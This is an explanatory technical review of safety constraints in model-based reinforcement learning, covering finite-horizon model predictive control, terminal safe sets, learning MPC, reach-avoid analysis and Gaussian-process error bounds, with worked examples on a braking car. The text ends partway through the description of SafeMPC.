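# Safety constraints in model-based reinforcement learning planning over finite horizons

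## Planning a few steps ahead with a learned model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program or robot, learns from the results of its actions how to do a task well. In the model-based form, the agent learns how its environment responds to actions and chooses what to do by predicting the results. Predicting further ahead takes more computing time and is less accurate, so the agent plans a limited number of steps and ignores whatever happens after the last one. A plan can therefore follow every safety rule and still leave a robot or a car in a state from which an accident is unavoidable. Researchers have tried to prevent this in two main ways. They require plans to end in states from which a known controller can keep the system safe, or they score each state by the worst that would happen afterward even under the most careful control.

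### The model and the planner

The *state* s is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. The *action* a is what the agent controls, such as the accelerator and the brake. A *task cost* c(s, a) measures how badly each step serves the task. Much of the literature instead maximises a reward, which is the cost with its sign reversed. A *dynamics model* f predicts the next state from the current state and action: s(k+1) = f(s(k), a(k)). An engineer can derive f from physics for a simple machine, but a model-based agent has to fit it to data, nowadays usually with a neural network.

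The agent gathers that data itself, in a loop. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, start with one trial under a random controller. They train the model on the recorded steps, run a new trial in which the agent plans with the model, add the results to the data and train again. The later data therefore concentrates on the states the agent reaches when it follows its plans. The method is attractive because it needs little data. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, it matched two leading methods that learn without a model, using an eighth of the data one needed and a 125th of what the other needed.

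Once f exists, choosing actions becomes an optimisation problem over the *planning horizon* H, the number of future steps a plan covers. Write C for the *constraint set*, the states that break no safety rule at this moment. From the current state s(0), the planner searches for the actions a(0), …, a(H−1) that

> minimise c(s(0), a(0)) + … + c(s(H−1), a(H−1))
>
> subject to s(k+1) = f(s(k), a(k)) for k = 0, …, H−1, and s(k) in C for k = 1, …, H.

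*Model predictive control* (MPC) solves this problem, carries out only the first action, measures the resulting state and solves the problem again from that state. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used it since the 1980s. Replanning limits the damage from a poor model because each new plan starts from a measured state rather than a predicted one. With replanning, the other H−1 actions in each plan serve only to evaluate the first, and the system may never carry them out.

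With a linear model and simple constraints, standard solvers find the best plan quickly. A neural network offers no such structure, and many agents search by sampling instead. A common choice is the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), which works as follows:

1. Start from a broad bell-shaped distribution over sequences of H actions.
2. Draw a batch of sequences from it, run each one through the model and add up its predicted cost.
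3. Keep the cheapest few, the "elites".
4. Reset the mean and spread of the distribution to those of the elites.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

CEM requires only predictions from the model. When scoring candidates, the planner enforces a safety rule by discarding or heavily penalising any sequence whose predicted states leave C. To test the search separately from the learned model, Chua and colleagues used the half-cheetah simulator itself for predictions. Five rounds of CEM with 500 candidates each did significantly better than 2,500 candidates drawn at random all at once.

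Planners use the same search with current *world models*, which are dynamics models that learn from images or other rich observations and predict in a compressed "latent" space. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), an encoder turns the current camera image and a picture of the goal into arrays of numbers. CEM uses the model to predict the result of each candidate action sequence in that space, and the basic cost is the mean squared difference between the predicted final array and the goal's array. The planner then executes one action and plans again.

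Planners can miss good plans even when they sample thousands of action sequences. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, examined three published world models on small pushing and navigation tasks. To plan with one of these models on a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the standard CEM planner draws 300 sequences a round, keeps the best 30 and runs 30 rounds. It therefore imagines 9,000 trajectories to choose a plan of 50 numbers, then carries out the whole plan before planning again, which is a looser form of MPC. Each model step covers several actions, and standard CEM draws those actions independently, so much of their variation cancels out within the step. Yin and colleagues instead drew one action per model step and held it for the whole step, without changing the models, cost functions or sampling budgets. Failures fell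 from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. This suggests that at least 55% of the original failures were due to the search, or 38% at the lower end of the statistical uncertainty.

An agent can fail because its model is wrong or its search is poor. A short horizon can also cause failure, even with a perfect model and a search that checks every plan.

### What counts as safe

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) rank safety requirements by strength in *Safe Learning in Robotics*. The strongest is the hard constraint, which requires that the system break no rule at any step. The optimisation problem above has this form, but it covers only the H steps of the plan.

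A *chance constraint* is weaker. It requires the system to satisfy the rule with at least a stated probability, which can apply to each step or to the whole run. The difference is large. If a robot stays within its limits with probability 0.99 at each step, independently, its chance of completing 100 steps without a violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A *joint* chance constraint bounds the probability of any violation in the entire run. It is usually closer to what an operator wants, but much harder to compute with.

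A limit on expected total cost is weaker still. Each step carries a safety cost, say 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the average total over many runs must stay below a threshold d. Reinforcement learning researchers call a task with such a limit a *constrained Markov decision process*. (A Markov decision process is the standard formal description of an agent's task, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.) Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the formulation to Altman's 1999 work and attribute its popularity to its convenience. The safety cost adds up over time just as the reward does, so an algorithm can combine the two into one sum with an adjustable weight and reuse its existing methods.

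A limit on expected violations also limits the joint probability of a violation, because the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number. A limit of 0.01 expected violations per run therefore guarantees that at most 1% of runs contain one, while a limit of 1 or more guarantees nothing about that probability. Using an expected-cost limit this way can also be much stricter than necessary. A robot that gets stuck in a forbidden area for 50 steps on one run in a hundred has an expected count of 0.5, although 99% of its runs have no violations.

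Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) raise a different objection to expected cost in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*: an average over runs doesn't directly show whether the current state is drifting towards a violation, and as violations become rarer, there is less to learn from. They trained four established expected-cost methods to brake a car for an obstacle and tested each from the same 15 starting states. Three of the four failed to stop the car in time from at least one state. The fourth always stopped in time, but its cost averaged 39% above the optimum. The paper proposes a rival method, and 15 starting states is a small sample, but the failures still matter because the task is among the easiest in safe control.

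### Safe now, and safe from now on

The braking car illustrates a distinction that applies to all of these definitions, between states where a failure has already happened and states where it can no longer be avoided. A car travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but it will. A textbook section, *The region of inevitable collision*, uses this example to define the set of states from which a crash will follow whatever the driver does. That region is hardly larger than the wall at low speed, and it grows dramatically as speed rises. *Inevitable collision states* gives a definition that also covers moving obstacles.

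What a planner needs is the complement of that region, or a part of it. A *safe set* contains states from which some known way of acting keeps the system within the constraint set from then on. Every state in a safe set also lies in the constraint set, but the reverse can fail badly. (The vocabulary is unsettled: Hao and colleagues call the constraint set itself the "safe set".)

A car on a line shows the difference exactly. Its state is a position p and a speed v ≥ 0. At each step, the position becomes p + v and the speed becomes v + a, where a is −1 (brake), 0 (coast) or 1 (accelerate). The car must keep p ≤ 10 because there is a wall just beyond that point, and its task is to travel as far as possible. The planner has the exact equations and can check every sequence of actions.

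Full braking from speed v carries the car a further v + (v−1) + … + 1 = v(v+1)/2. The car can therefore stay out of the wall from (p, v) exactly when

> p + v(v+1)/2 ≤ 10.

That inequality describes the largest safe set, while the constraint set is simply p ≤ 10.

Suppose the car starts at (4, 3), where full braking would stop it exactly at 10, and plans two steps ahead. The first step takes it to position 7 whatever it does, since an action changes only the speed. The second takes it to 10 + a, where a is the first action. Accelerating would break the rule, braking would end at 9 and coasting would end at 10, so the planner coasts. This plan obeys the rule at both steps, but after the first step the car is at (7, 3). Its next step ends at 10, and even if it brakes, it still has speed 2 there, so the step after that ends at 12 and no plan can keep to the rule.

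Planning three steps ahead solves this case. The position after three steps from (4, 3) is 13 + 2a(0) + a(1), which only braking twice in a row reduces to 10. The car brakes, replans and brakes again, passing through (7, 2) and (9, 1) before stopping at (10, 0).

If it starts at (−5, 5) instead, full braking would again stop it exactly at 10. Coasting for three steps takes it to 0, 5 and 10, and no permitted three-step plan gets further, so the planner coasts. After the first step it is at (0, 5), and full braking from there leads to positions 5, 9 and 12.

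A longer horizon moves the trap to higher speeds but doesn't remove it. For any horizon H, suppose the car is moving at speed 2H−1 and is at the last position from which full braking still works. Coasting for H steps then takes it exactly to 10, and no permitted plan covers more distance. A finite horizon is enough only if the car's speed is limited. If the car can never exceed speed V, a horizon of V+1 is enough, because the steps after the first action give it time to stop completely.

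Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same behaviour in a more realistic braking task, with steps of 0.1 seconds and braking of at most 10 m/s². Their MPC controller minimises braking, and they varied how many steps ahead it had to avoid a collision. With few steps, the car crashed from states in which prompt braking would have prevented the crash. The controller also found permitted plans in states where a crash was already unavoidable, because the collision would happen after the last step it checked. Both errors shrank as the horizon grew, and at ten steps they had almost disappeared. Ten steps of full braking reduce the car's speed by 10 m/s, so the ten-step result is specific to that car and the speeds they tested, and a faster car would need more steps.

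### Why the horizon stays short

Even if a long enough horizon solves the problem, planning further ahead with a learned model soon takes a lot of computation. The car has three actions, so there are 59,049 possible ten-step plans, and a robot with continuous actions has to search a space that gains dimensions with every step. Predictions also become less accurate, because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction and errors compound. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes long uncorrected predictions as intrinsically brittle in scenes with rich images and a lot of physical contact. In the half-cheetah experiments of Chua and colleagues, models that gave a single prediction, with no estimate of their own uncertainty, performed poorly once the horizon was too long. Their method, which follows many possible futures through five networks, performed better,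 partly because its predictions spread out over time and the distant future stopped influencing the choice of action. This helps with the task but does little to prevent a collision far ahead.

Optimisation makes model errors more dangerous than their average size suggests. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that an agent can exploit errors in its model to obtain high predicted rewards, with potentially catastrophic results. A planner picks the plan that scores best among thousands of candidates, and a plan can score well because the model is wrong about it. Longer plans have more steps at which such errors can occur.

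A two-step plan would have been enough for the car if the planner had also required the plan's last state to satisfy p + v(v+1)/2 ≤ 10. Control engineers call this kind of condition a *terminal constraint*, and with it the car would have braked at (4, 3). But deriving that formula required knowing the car's equations exactly, and a neural network trained on a robot's past movements doesn't provide such a formula. A planner that uses a learned model therefore needs another way to account for what happens after a short plan ends.

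## Plans that must end in a safe set, with known dynamics (to 2016)

Control engineers had a remedy for the braking car's problem before anyone planned with neural networks. They kept the short horizon and added two things to the optimisation: a condition on the last state of the plan, and an estimate of the cost still to come after it. Write A for the set of actions the machine can take, S for a safe set and Q(s) for the estimated task cost still to come from state s. From the current state s(0), the planner now searches for the actions a(0), …, a(H−1) that

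> minimise c(s(0), a(0)) + … + c(s(H−1), a(H−1)) + Q(s(H))
>
> subject to s(k+1) = f(s(k), a(k)) and a(k) in A for k = 0, …, H−1, s(k) in C for k = 1, …, H−1, and s(H) in S.

The last condition is the terminal constraint. Q, which control engineers call the terminal cost, is a *task value function*, an estimate of the cost or reward still to come after a plan ends. S rules out plans that end in a trap, and Q accounts for progress that brings a benefit only after the plan ends. Without Q, a delivery robot penalized for using energy might stand still whenever its destination was more than H steps away.

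### Why a permitted plan always exists

The terminal constraint works only if S is *control invariant*, meaning that S is a subset of C and every state s in S has an action a in A such that f(s, a) is also in S. A system that starts in S can therefore stay there forever without breaking a rule. A *backup policy* κ is a known controller that picks such an action in every state of S.

Control invariance gives MPC a property called *recursive feasibility*: if a permitted plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. Ding, Bhave and Deka (2026), in *Reach-Avoid Model Predictive Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility via Input Constrained Backstepping*, call this a more fundamental requirement than the safety constraints themselves. The proof builds each new plan out of the old one:

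1. Suppose the planner has a permitted plan a(0), …, a(H−1), which passes through the states s(1), …, s(H) and ends in S.
2. The system carries out a(0). Because the model is exact, it arrives at s(1) as predicted.
3. Drop a(0) from the plan. The remaining H−1 actions lead from s(1) to s(H) through states that the planner has already checked.
4. Append the backup action κ(s(H)). Since s(H) is in S and S is control invariant, this action leads to another state in S.
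5. The sequence a(1), …, a(H−1), κ(s(H)) therefore has H actions, breaks no rule and ends in S. It is a permitted plan from s(1), and the same argument applies at the next step.

The argument does not require the plans to be optimal. A sampling planner such as CEM may fail to find a permitted plan at some step, but it can then use the rest of the old plan with one backup action added at the end. However, step 2 requires an exact model, and the proof applies only to systems that start with a permitted plan.

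A similar comparison shows that the system makes progress on its task. Suppose that, for every s in S,

> Q(s) ≥ c(s, κ(s)) + Q(f(s, κ(s))),

so that Q never underestimates what the backup policy will pay. The new plan from step 5 saves c(s(0), a(0)), which the system has already paid. It adds the cost of one backup step, but Q falls by at least as much. The cost of the best plan therefore drops at every step by at least the cost just paid. If every step away from the target costs something, the system has to approach the target, given some continuity conditions.

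### The braking car again

The braking car's largest safe set, p + v(v+1)/2 ≤ 10, contains the states from which full braking stops the car within the limit. Braking leaves the stopping point unchanged, coasting moves it forward by v, and accelerating moves it forward by 2v + 1. The set is control invariant because a moving car can brake and a stationary car can stay where it is.

At (4, 3) the stopping point is already 10, and coasting would move it to 13, so a two-step planner with this terminal constraint has to brake twice. The car covers 5 units in those two steps instead of 6. The constraint also works for the start at (−5, 5), where a three-step horizon failed without it. With the constraint, a two-step horizon is enough at any speed from which the car can still stop.

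*Conservatism* is performance lost because a method forbids safe actions. The lost unit of distance isn't conservatism, since coasting at (4, 3) would have led to a crash. A smaller safe set can cause conservatism, though. Suppose the engineer doesn't know the stopping formula and takes S to be the set of parked states, with v = 0 and p ≤ 10. This set is also control invariant, and its advantage is that an engineer can often identify states of rest for a complicated machine.

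Suppose the car starts at (0, 0), plans two steps ahead, and maximises its position at the end of the plan. If plans must end in the full safe set, it accelerates to speed 3 and comes to rest at 10 after seven steps. If plans must end with the car parked, it takes eleven steps, because it can never go faster than speed 1 and still stop in the one step that remains after its next action. From (4, 3) this second planner has no permitted plan, because stopping takes three steps. A longer horizon H would raise the speed limit, which is H−1, but it would also bring back the computation that the terminal constraint was meant to avoid.

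A large safe set with a short horizon is therefore attractive, but finding the set is difficult. The car has only two state variables, and a formula gives its safe set. For nonlinear systems in general, Ding and colleagues call constructing the set "nontrivial", and the methods available by 2016 often gave conservative approximations.

### Learning the safe set from successful runs

Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, used recorded data to avoid the construction. Their method is for a machine that repeats one task, such as a racing car driving laps. If a run reaches its target without violating a constraint, every state along the way is known to be safe without any computation, because the recorded actions lead from that state to the target.

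Every run starts in the same state and has the same target, an equilibrium where the system stays if it takes no action. The *sampled safe set* before each run contains all states visited in earlier successful runs. It is control invariant because each stored state before the target has a recorded action that leads to the next one, and the system can stay at the target. For a stored state s, the terminal cost Q(s) is the cost accumulated from s to the end of the run, or the lowest such cost if several runs visited s. Q is infinite everywhere else. *Learning model predictive control* solves the optimisation problem at the start of this section with the sampled safe set as S and this terminal cost as Q, and updates both after each run.

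As an example, the creeping car must now park at 10 in as few steps as possible, so each step costs 1 until it arrives. Run 0 is the eleven-step run, which passed through (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) and so on to (9, 1) and (10, 0). From (0, 1) the car needed ten more steps, so Q(0, 1) = 10. Likewise, Q(2, 1) = 8 and Q(3, 1) = 7.

In run 1 the car plans two steps ahead, and each plan must end in one of these stored states. At (0, 0) it accelerates as before. At (0, 1) it could coast twice to (2, 1), for a total of 2 + 8 = 10, or accelerate and then brake, passing through (1, 2) to (3, 1), for a total of 2 + 7 = 9. The second total is lower, so it accelerates. It plans the same way at every step, continues through (3, 2), (5, 2), (7, 2) and (9, 1) to (10, 0), and finishes the run in seven steps. That is the fewest possible, because a car that starts and ends at rest can cover at most 9 units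 in six steps. The car reached speed 2 for the first time, and every plan ended in a state from which it had already parked.

For the general method, Rosolia and Borrelli prove that the planner has a permitted plan at every step of every run after the first successful one. At the start of a run, the first H actions of an earlier successful run are a permitted plan, because both runs begin in the same state. After that, the shifting argument applies, with the recorded action as the backup action. They also use the falling cost of the best plan to show that the system converges to the target in every run.

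The second result is that the cost never rises from one run to the next. Two inequalities are enough:

> cost of run j−1 ≥ cost of the best plan at the start of run j ≥ cost of run j.

The left inequality holds because the first H steps of the previous run, followed by Q, are a candidate plan, and Q is at most the cost that run incurred after those steps. The right inequality holds because the cost of the best plan drops at each step by at least the cost just incurred and reaches zero at the target, so the total cost of the run cannot exceed the cost of the plan at the start.

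A cost that never rises could still stop falling while it is high, and the third result addresses this under stronger assumptions. The full problem must be strictly convex, which rules out separate local optima, and the horizon must be longer than one step. The runs must also settle on one trajectory, and the system must be able to adjust the states on it slightly without violating a constraint. Then no other route between any two states on that trajectory has a lower cost, however far apart they are. Rosolia and Borrelli assume, but do not prove, that the runs settle. For problems that aren't convex, such as driving around an obstacle, a version of this argument can establish at most a local optimum.

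### Tests on a linear system and a simple car

Their first test uses almost the same equations as the braking car, but the action can be any number from −1 to 1, and position and speed must both stay between −4 and 4. The goal is to bring the system to rest at the origin while minimising the summed squares of position, speed and action. This is a constrained linear-quadratic problem, and its exact solution is available for comparison. The system starts at position −3.95 with speed −0.05, very near the lower position limit and moving towards it.

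A simple hand-designed controller produced run 0, which had a cost of 57.20. The first run of learning MPC, with a horizon of four steps, reduced the cost to 49.93, and by the ninth run it had settled at 49.92. The final trajectory was within 0.00002 of the exact optimum at every step.

The second test is harder because it isn't convex. It uses a *Dubins car*, a standard simplified vehicle. In this version, the controller chooses the heading and the acceleration at each step, with acceleration limited to 1 in either direction. The car has to travel 54 units around an elliptical obstacle, starting and ending at rest, in as few steps as possible. A brute-force search supplied a first route of 39 steps. Later runs took 21, 18, 17 and 16 steps, and then the method stopped improving. A conventional solver that started from the 16-step route and planned the whole trip at once returned the same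 route. This suggests that the route is locally optimal, though a solver started elsewhere might have found a different local optimum.

Rosolia and Borrelli then tested the controller without giving it the acceleration limit. It started with an estimate of 0.25, when the true limit was 1. They added the current estimate and its error to the state and penalized the error in the cost, so that the controller would learn the limit as well as drive. The combined cost fell from 65 to 16.6 in seven runs, and the car again made the trip in 16 steps. This is a modest form of learning the dynamics, because the controller had the correct equations apart from one number and could calculate its error in that number from the car's measured motion.

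All of these tests were simulations of systems with a handful of state variables. The proofs also depend on conditions that a robot outside the laboratory will seldom fully meet. The model must match the system exactly, and someone has to provide a first successful run. Rosolia and Borrelli say that disturbances void all the guarantees, as they do for any version of MPC that ignores them. They consider the first run a mild requirement, since a racing car can always begin with a very slow lap, but it is harder to meet for a task that nobody knows how to do safely. The task also has to repeat from the same starting state, because a car that begins somewhere else may be unable to reach any stored state within H steps, and then it has no permitted plan.

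The sampled safe set also makes planning harder to compute. It is a list of separate points, and the planner has to decide which one to aim for. The optimisation is therefore a *mixed-integer* problem, with both discrete and continuous choices, which is much harder to solve than a smooth problem of the same size. Rosolia and Borrelli reduce the work by skipping any stored state whose Q exceeds the cost of the plan from the previous step, since aiming for it cannot give a better plan. They can also try the remaining states in parallel. Both measures keep the guarantees, but the list still grows with every run.

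### Filling in the gaps between stored states

For linear systems there is a much better solution. Rosolia and Borrelli (2017), in a second paper titled *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, let a plan end at any weighted average of stored states. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the stored states, the shape that a rubber band would make around them. To see that it is control invariant, write a state in the hull as

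> s = λ₁s₁ + … + λₙsₙ,

where the s's on the right are stored states and the weights λ are non-negative and sum to 1. Take the same weighted average of the actions recorded at those states. In a linear system, this leads to the same weighted average of the states that followed, which is again in the hull. If the constraints on states and actions are convex, the averages obey them too. For Q(s), the method uses the lowest weighted average of stored costs that produces s.

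The planner then solves a smooth convex problem. On the linear-quadratic test, the convex method converged to the same cost as the original method in 40 seconds instead of two hours. In theory, it reaches the global optimum with any horizon longer than one step, provided that the runs settle. In practice, it converged in eight runs with a four-step horizon, but with two steps it took 44 runs and ended with a cost 0.13% away from the optimum. From another starting state, the two-step version took 74 runs and ended 0.42% away. A longer horizon gives each plan more room to depart from what the system has done before.

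Averaging isn't always safe when the dynamics are nonlinear or the constraints aren't convex. If one run of the Dubins car passed the obstacle on the left and another on the right, the midpoint between them could lie inside the obstacle. Rosolia and Borrelli still used the convex hull for real-time autonomous racing, and it improved lap times over successive laps, but without the guarantees.

### Allowing for disturbances

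Rosolia, Zhang and Borrelli (2019), in *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks*, dropped the assumption that the system moves exactly as predicted. At each step, an unknown disturbance w shifts the next state, and the designer knows only a bound on its size. A successful run from a stored state therefore shows only that its actions worked against the disturbances in that run. A car may have parked from (9, 1) on a calm day, but with a tailwind the same braking action could take it past 10.

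In a *robust* control invariant set S, every state must have a single action that leads back into S whatever permitted disturbance occurs. To build one, Rosolia and colleagues make the planner choose feedback rules instead of fixed actions, so that each planned action can respond to the disturbances before it. They then store every state that the disturbances could have produced under those rules, including states the system never visited. The new safe set is the convex hull of these states and the previous safe set. The process starts from a small region around the target, and the designer must already know how to keep the system inside that region.

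They tested it on the linear system from before, with limits of ±10 on position and speed and disturbances of up to 0.1 in each. With a horizon of three steps, the cost without disturbances fell from 863.4 to 828.0 after one run and barely changed afterwards. In a second experiment, they began each run at the edge of the region from which the controller had a permitted plan. This enlarged the safe set until it reached the limits on the state. In 100 simulations with random disturbances, the system then stayed within its limits and reached the target every time.

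Computing the guarantee is slow. Choosing each action took about 4.6 seconds on average for a system with two state variables, and in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the horizon. The backup policy for the finished safe set took 5 milliseconds, and its average control cost was only about 4% higher, at 80 against 77.1. For this system, at least, the safe set and its backup policy provided most of the benefit of learning MPC, and a designer could do the slow planning in advance.

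### Continuous safe sets for nonlinear systems

*Model Predictive Control with Reach-avoid Analysis* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the stored points with a continuous region without requiring the system to be linear. It also changed the goal to a *reach-avoid* task, in which the system must enter a target region in finite time and obey the constraints until it gets there. For example, a spacecraft may have to dock at a given speed. It cannot stay in the target region, so the region isn't control invariant.

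After each run, the method fits a controller to the recorded actions and searches for a bounded function g of the state that satisfies three conditions. Outside the constraint set, g is zero or negative. Inside the target region, g is at most some number M. Everywhere else in the constraint set, one step under the fitted controller multiplies g by at least λ, a number slightly above 1. If g is positive at the start, it keeps growing until the system reaches the target. The system cannot leave the constraint set on the way, because g would have to become zero or negative. Since g can't grow beyond M, the system reaches the target from a starting state s in at most log(M/g(s)) / log λ steps.

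The states where g is positive form the *reach-avoid set*, and plans must end inside it. The terminal constraint also requires g at the end of each plan to be at least λ times its value at the end of the previous plan. The shifting argument then works as before, with the fitted controller as the backup policy. Ren and colleagues prove that the planner always has a permitted plan and that the cost doesn't rise between runs, provided each reach-avoid set contains the run used to build it. The protection ends when the system reaches the target region, so the guarantee is weaker than a safe set's unless some controller can take over there.

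Ren and colleagues compared the new method with learning MPC on three simulated systems. On a linear model of a drone, both methods reached a cost of 215.1, the new one in 6.3 seconds of computing and learning MPC in 8.2. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system with two state variables, the new method cut the cost from 64.3 to 29.3 in three runs and 31 seconds, while learning MPC was still at 34.9 after eight runs and 9,469 seconds. On a version with three state variables, the new method reduced the cost from 1.35 to 0.83, while learning MPC failed to improve on the first run. Ren and colleagues used a quadratic approximation for Q in these tests, fitted to a few hundred sampled states, so their theorem about cost doesn't strictly apply, although the cost fell in every run.

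The new method still needs a first successful run and a known model. Guaranteeing that g meets its conditions also requires dynamics and constraints that polynomials can describe. For other systems, Ren and colleagues suggest checking the conditions at sampled states, which has worked well in practice elsewhere but doesn't prove that they hold between the samples.

Ding and colleagues added motor limits to an earlier method for building reach-avoid sets for nonlinear systems. The earlier method assumed unlimited control effort, so its sets can include states from which a real motor is too weak to reach the target safely. Ding and colleagues carry the motor's limits back through the construction, so that the set contains only states from which a controller within those limits can succeed. With this set as the terminal constraint, they prove recursive feasibility for a controller that updates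 often enough. The exact computation is impractical for systems with many state variables, so they check the limits at sampled states instead. Their construction also requires the system's equations of motion, which a model-based reinforcement learning agent has to estimate from data.

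## Error bounds for learned dynamics (from 2017)

The proof that a permitted plan always exists assumes that the system arrives exactly where the model predicts, which seldom happens with a learned model. Suppose the braking car's brakes are slightly worn, so that each braking action reduces its speed by 0.9 instead of the 1 in the planner's model. At (4, 3) the two-step planner with the terminal constraint plans to brake twice, passing through (7, 2) to (9, 1), from which the model predicts the car can stop at 10. After one step the car is at (7, 2.1). Even in the planner's model, full braking from there takes the car to 10.2 in two steps, so the 0.1 error in speed leaves no permitted plan. Following the old plan also fails, because the real car goes to 9.1 and then 10.3.

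A wrong model can also produce a wrong safe set. In *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), a model of an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright, had the wrong mass and friction, and the resulting safe set included unsafe states.

A planner can account for model error by assuming a fixed bound on it, as robust learning MPC does with disturbances. But a learned model is usually accurate near its data and poor elsewhere, so a single bound has to cover the worst error at any state. From 2017, researchers combined planning and safe sets with a model that includes an error estimate for each state and action.

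### Error bars from a Gaussian process

These methods usually start from a rough model h, such as the equations of motion with an inaccurate mass. The true dynamics are f(z) = h(z) + g(z), where z = (s, a) is a state-action pair and g is the unknown error in h. At each step, subtracting the state h predicted from the state that followed gives a noisy measurement of g.

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that treats g as a random function. It relies on a *kernel* k(z, z′), a formula for how closely the values of g at two inputs are related. Typical kernels are high for inputs that are close together and fall towards zero with distance. Let y be the list of measured errors, K the table of kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, k(z) the list of kernel values between z and each measured input, and ρ the size of the measurement noise. The process then estimates g(z) by a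 mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z):

> μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + ρ²I)⁻¹ y
>
> σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + ρ²I)⁻¹ k(z)

Suppose k(z, z) = 1, ρ = 0.1 and the agent has one measurement. Then σ is about 0.1 at the measured input, 0.87 where the kernel value has fallen to 0.5, and 1 far away, as it was before the measurement. A system with several state variables needs a separate estimate for each.

Safety proofs need these error bars to be wide enough. The *calibrated-error assumption* is that, with probability at least 1−δ,

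> |μ(z) − g(z)| ≤ β σ(z)

for every input z and after every update of the model. Data alone can't justify this, since an arbitrary g could jump between two measured points. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, therefore assume that g is smooth. To be exact, they assume that g belongs to the family of functions the kernel generates (its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*) and that its norm there, a measure of complexity, is at most B. The assumption then holds with

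> β = B + 4ρ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where γ is the most information about g that the measurements collected so far could have provided, wherever the agent had taken them.

Some made-up numbers show what matters in this formula. With B = 2, ρ = 0.05, γ = 20 and δ = 1%, β is 3.0. Reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.01%, raises β only to 3.1, but doubling B raises it to 5.0. A very small failure probability is therefore cheap, provided that B is right. Someone has to supply B in advance, and the data can't confirm it, because g could be rougher in places where nobody has measured it. (Some later planners for world models instead set their error bounds from held-out data, using a technique called conformal prediction.)

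### Growing a safe set from measurements

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) used such error bars to enlarge a safe set while improving a policy. Its main tool is a *Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else. If one step under the policy lowers V from every state in the region where V(s) ≤ b, except the target, then a system that starts in the region stays there and eventually settles at the target. Control engineers call such a region a *region of attraction*. If it lies within the constraint set, it is a safe set with the policy as its backup policy. A task value function can serve as V when every state away from the target has a positive cost, because the remaining cost then falls with each step.

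With a learned model, the next state is uncertain, and so is the value of V there. Berkenkamp and colleagues calculate the highest value consistent with the error bars. At each state on a grid, they check that this value is below the current V by a margin that covers the gaps between grid points. The largest level b that passes the check defines a region that, with probability at least 1−δ, lies inside the true region of attraction.

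The agent starts with a policy that is safe near the target and repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy and find the largest region that passes the check.
2. Among the states in the region and the actions certain to keep the system there, find the pair with the most uncertain outcome.
3. Drive to that state, take the action and add the result to the model, using the current policy as a backup on the way.

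Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method needs only a finite number of measurements to match an agent that knows from the start, to a chosen accuracy, the outcomes within its safe set. The proof assumes the agent can reach every state it wants to measure.

They tested a practical version, without that exploration guarantee, on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover beyond a certain angle. The rough model underestimated the mass and left out friction, and the policy was a small neural network. After 50 measurements, the estimated region had grown and still lay inside the true one. The policy performed far better than the initial one, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

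The grid limits the method to small systems like the pendulum, which has two state variables, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. The test fixed β at 2 because the theoretical value is cautious and slows learning. With β = 2, the error bars are likely to hold at any one state, but it no longer follows that they are likely to hold at all states at once.

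### Plans that contain the true trajectory

Koller and colleagues applied the same error bars to planning in a method called SafeMPC. At each step, the agent only has to find a plan that leads back to a small safe set it already has, rather than certify a large region in advance. They published the method in 2018 and extended it to reinforcement learning tasks in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

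SafeMPC plans with sets of possible states. The first set R(0) contains only the current state, which the agent is assumed to know exactly. Each later set is an ellipsoid, a stretched and rotated ball, that contains every state the system could have reached if the error bars are right. To get from R(k) to R(k+1), the planner does the following:

1. Approximate h by a linear function around the centre of R(k). A linear function turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid.
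2. Shift the result by μ, the estimated error of h at the centre.
3. Widen it in each state variable by βσ + L₁r + L₂r²/2, where r is the distance from the centre of R(k) to its farthest point.
4. Enclose the result in a single ellipsoid, which is usually slightly larger than necessary.

In step 3, βσ covers the uncertainty about g at the centre. The other two terms are needed because the planner applies its estimates at the centre to the whole ellipsoid. L₁ limits how fast g can change between states, and L₂ limits how fast the slope of h can change.

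The ellipsoids can grow quickly, because each is built from the last. If every step multiplies the existing width by 1.2 and adds 0.1, the width is 0.1 after one step, 0.36 after three and 0.74 after five. SafeMPC limits this growth by planning feedback rules, as robust learning MPC does. Each action is a planned part plus a correction proportional to the state's distance from the ellipsoid's centre. If the corrections reduce the multiplier from 1.2 to 0.7, the width is 0.28 after five steps and never exceeds a third. The designer chooses the strength of the corrections beforehand, because optimising it together with the plan was numerically difficult.

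Over a *safety horizon* of T steps, the planner then solves this problem:

> minimise the task objective
>
> subject to R(k+1) containing every possible successor of R(k) for k = 0, …, T−1, R(k) inside C for k = 1, …, T−1, and R(T) inside S,

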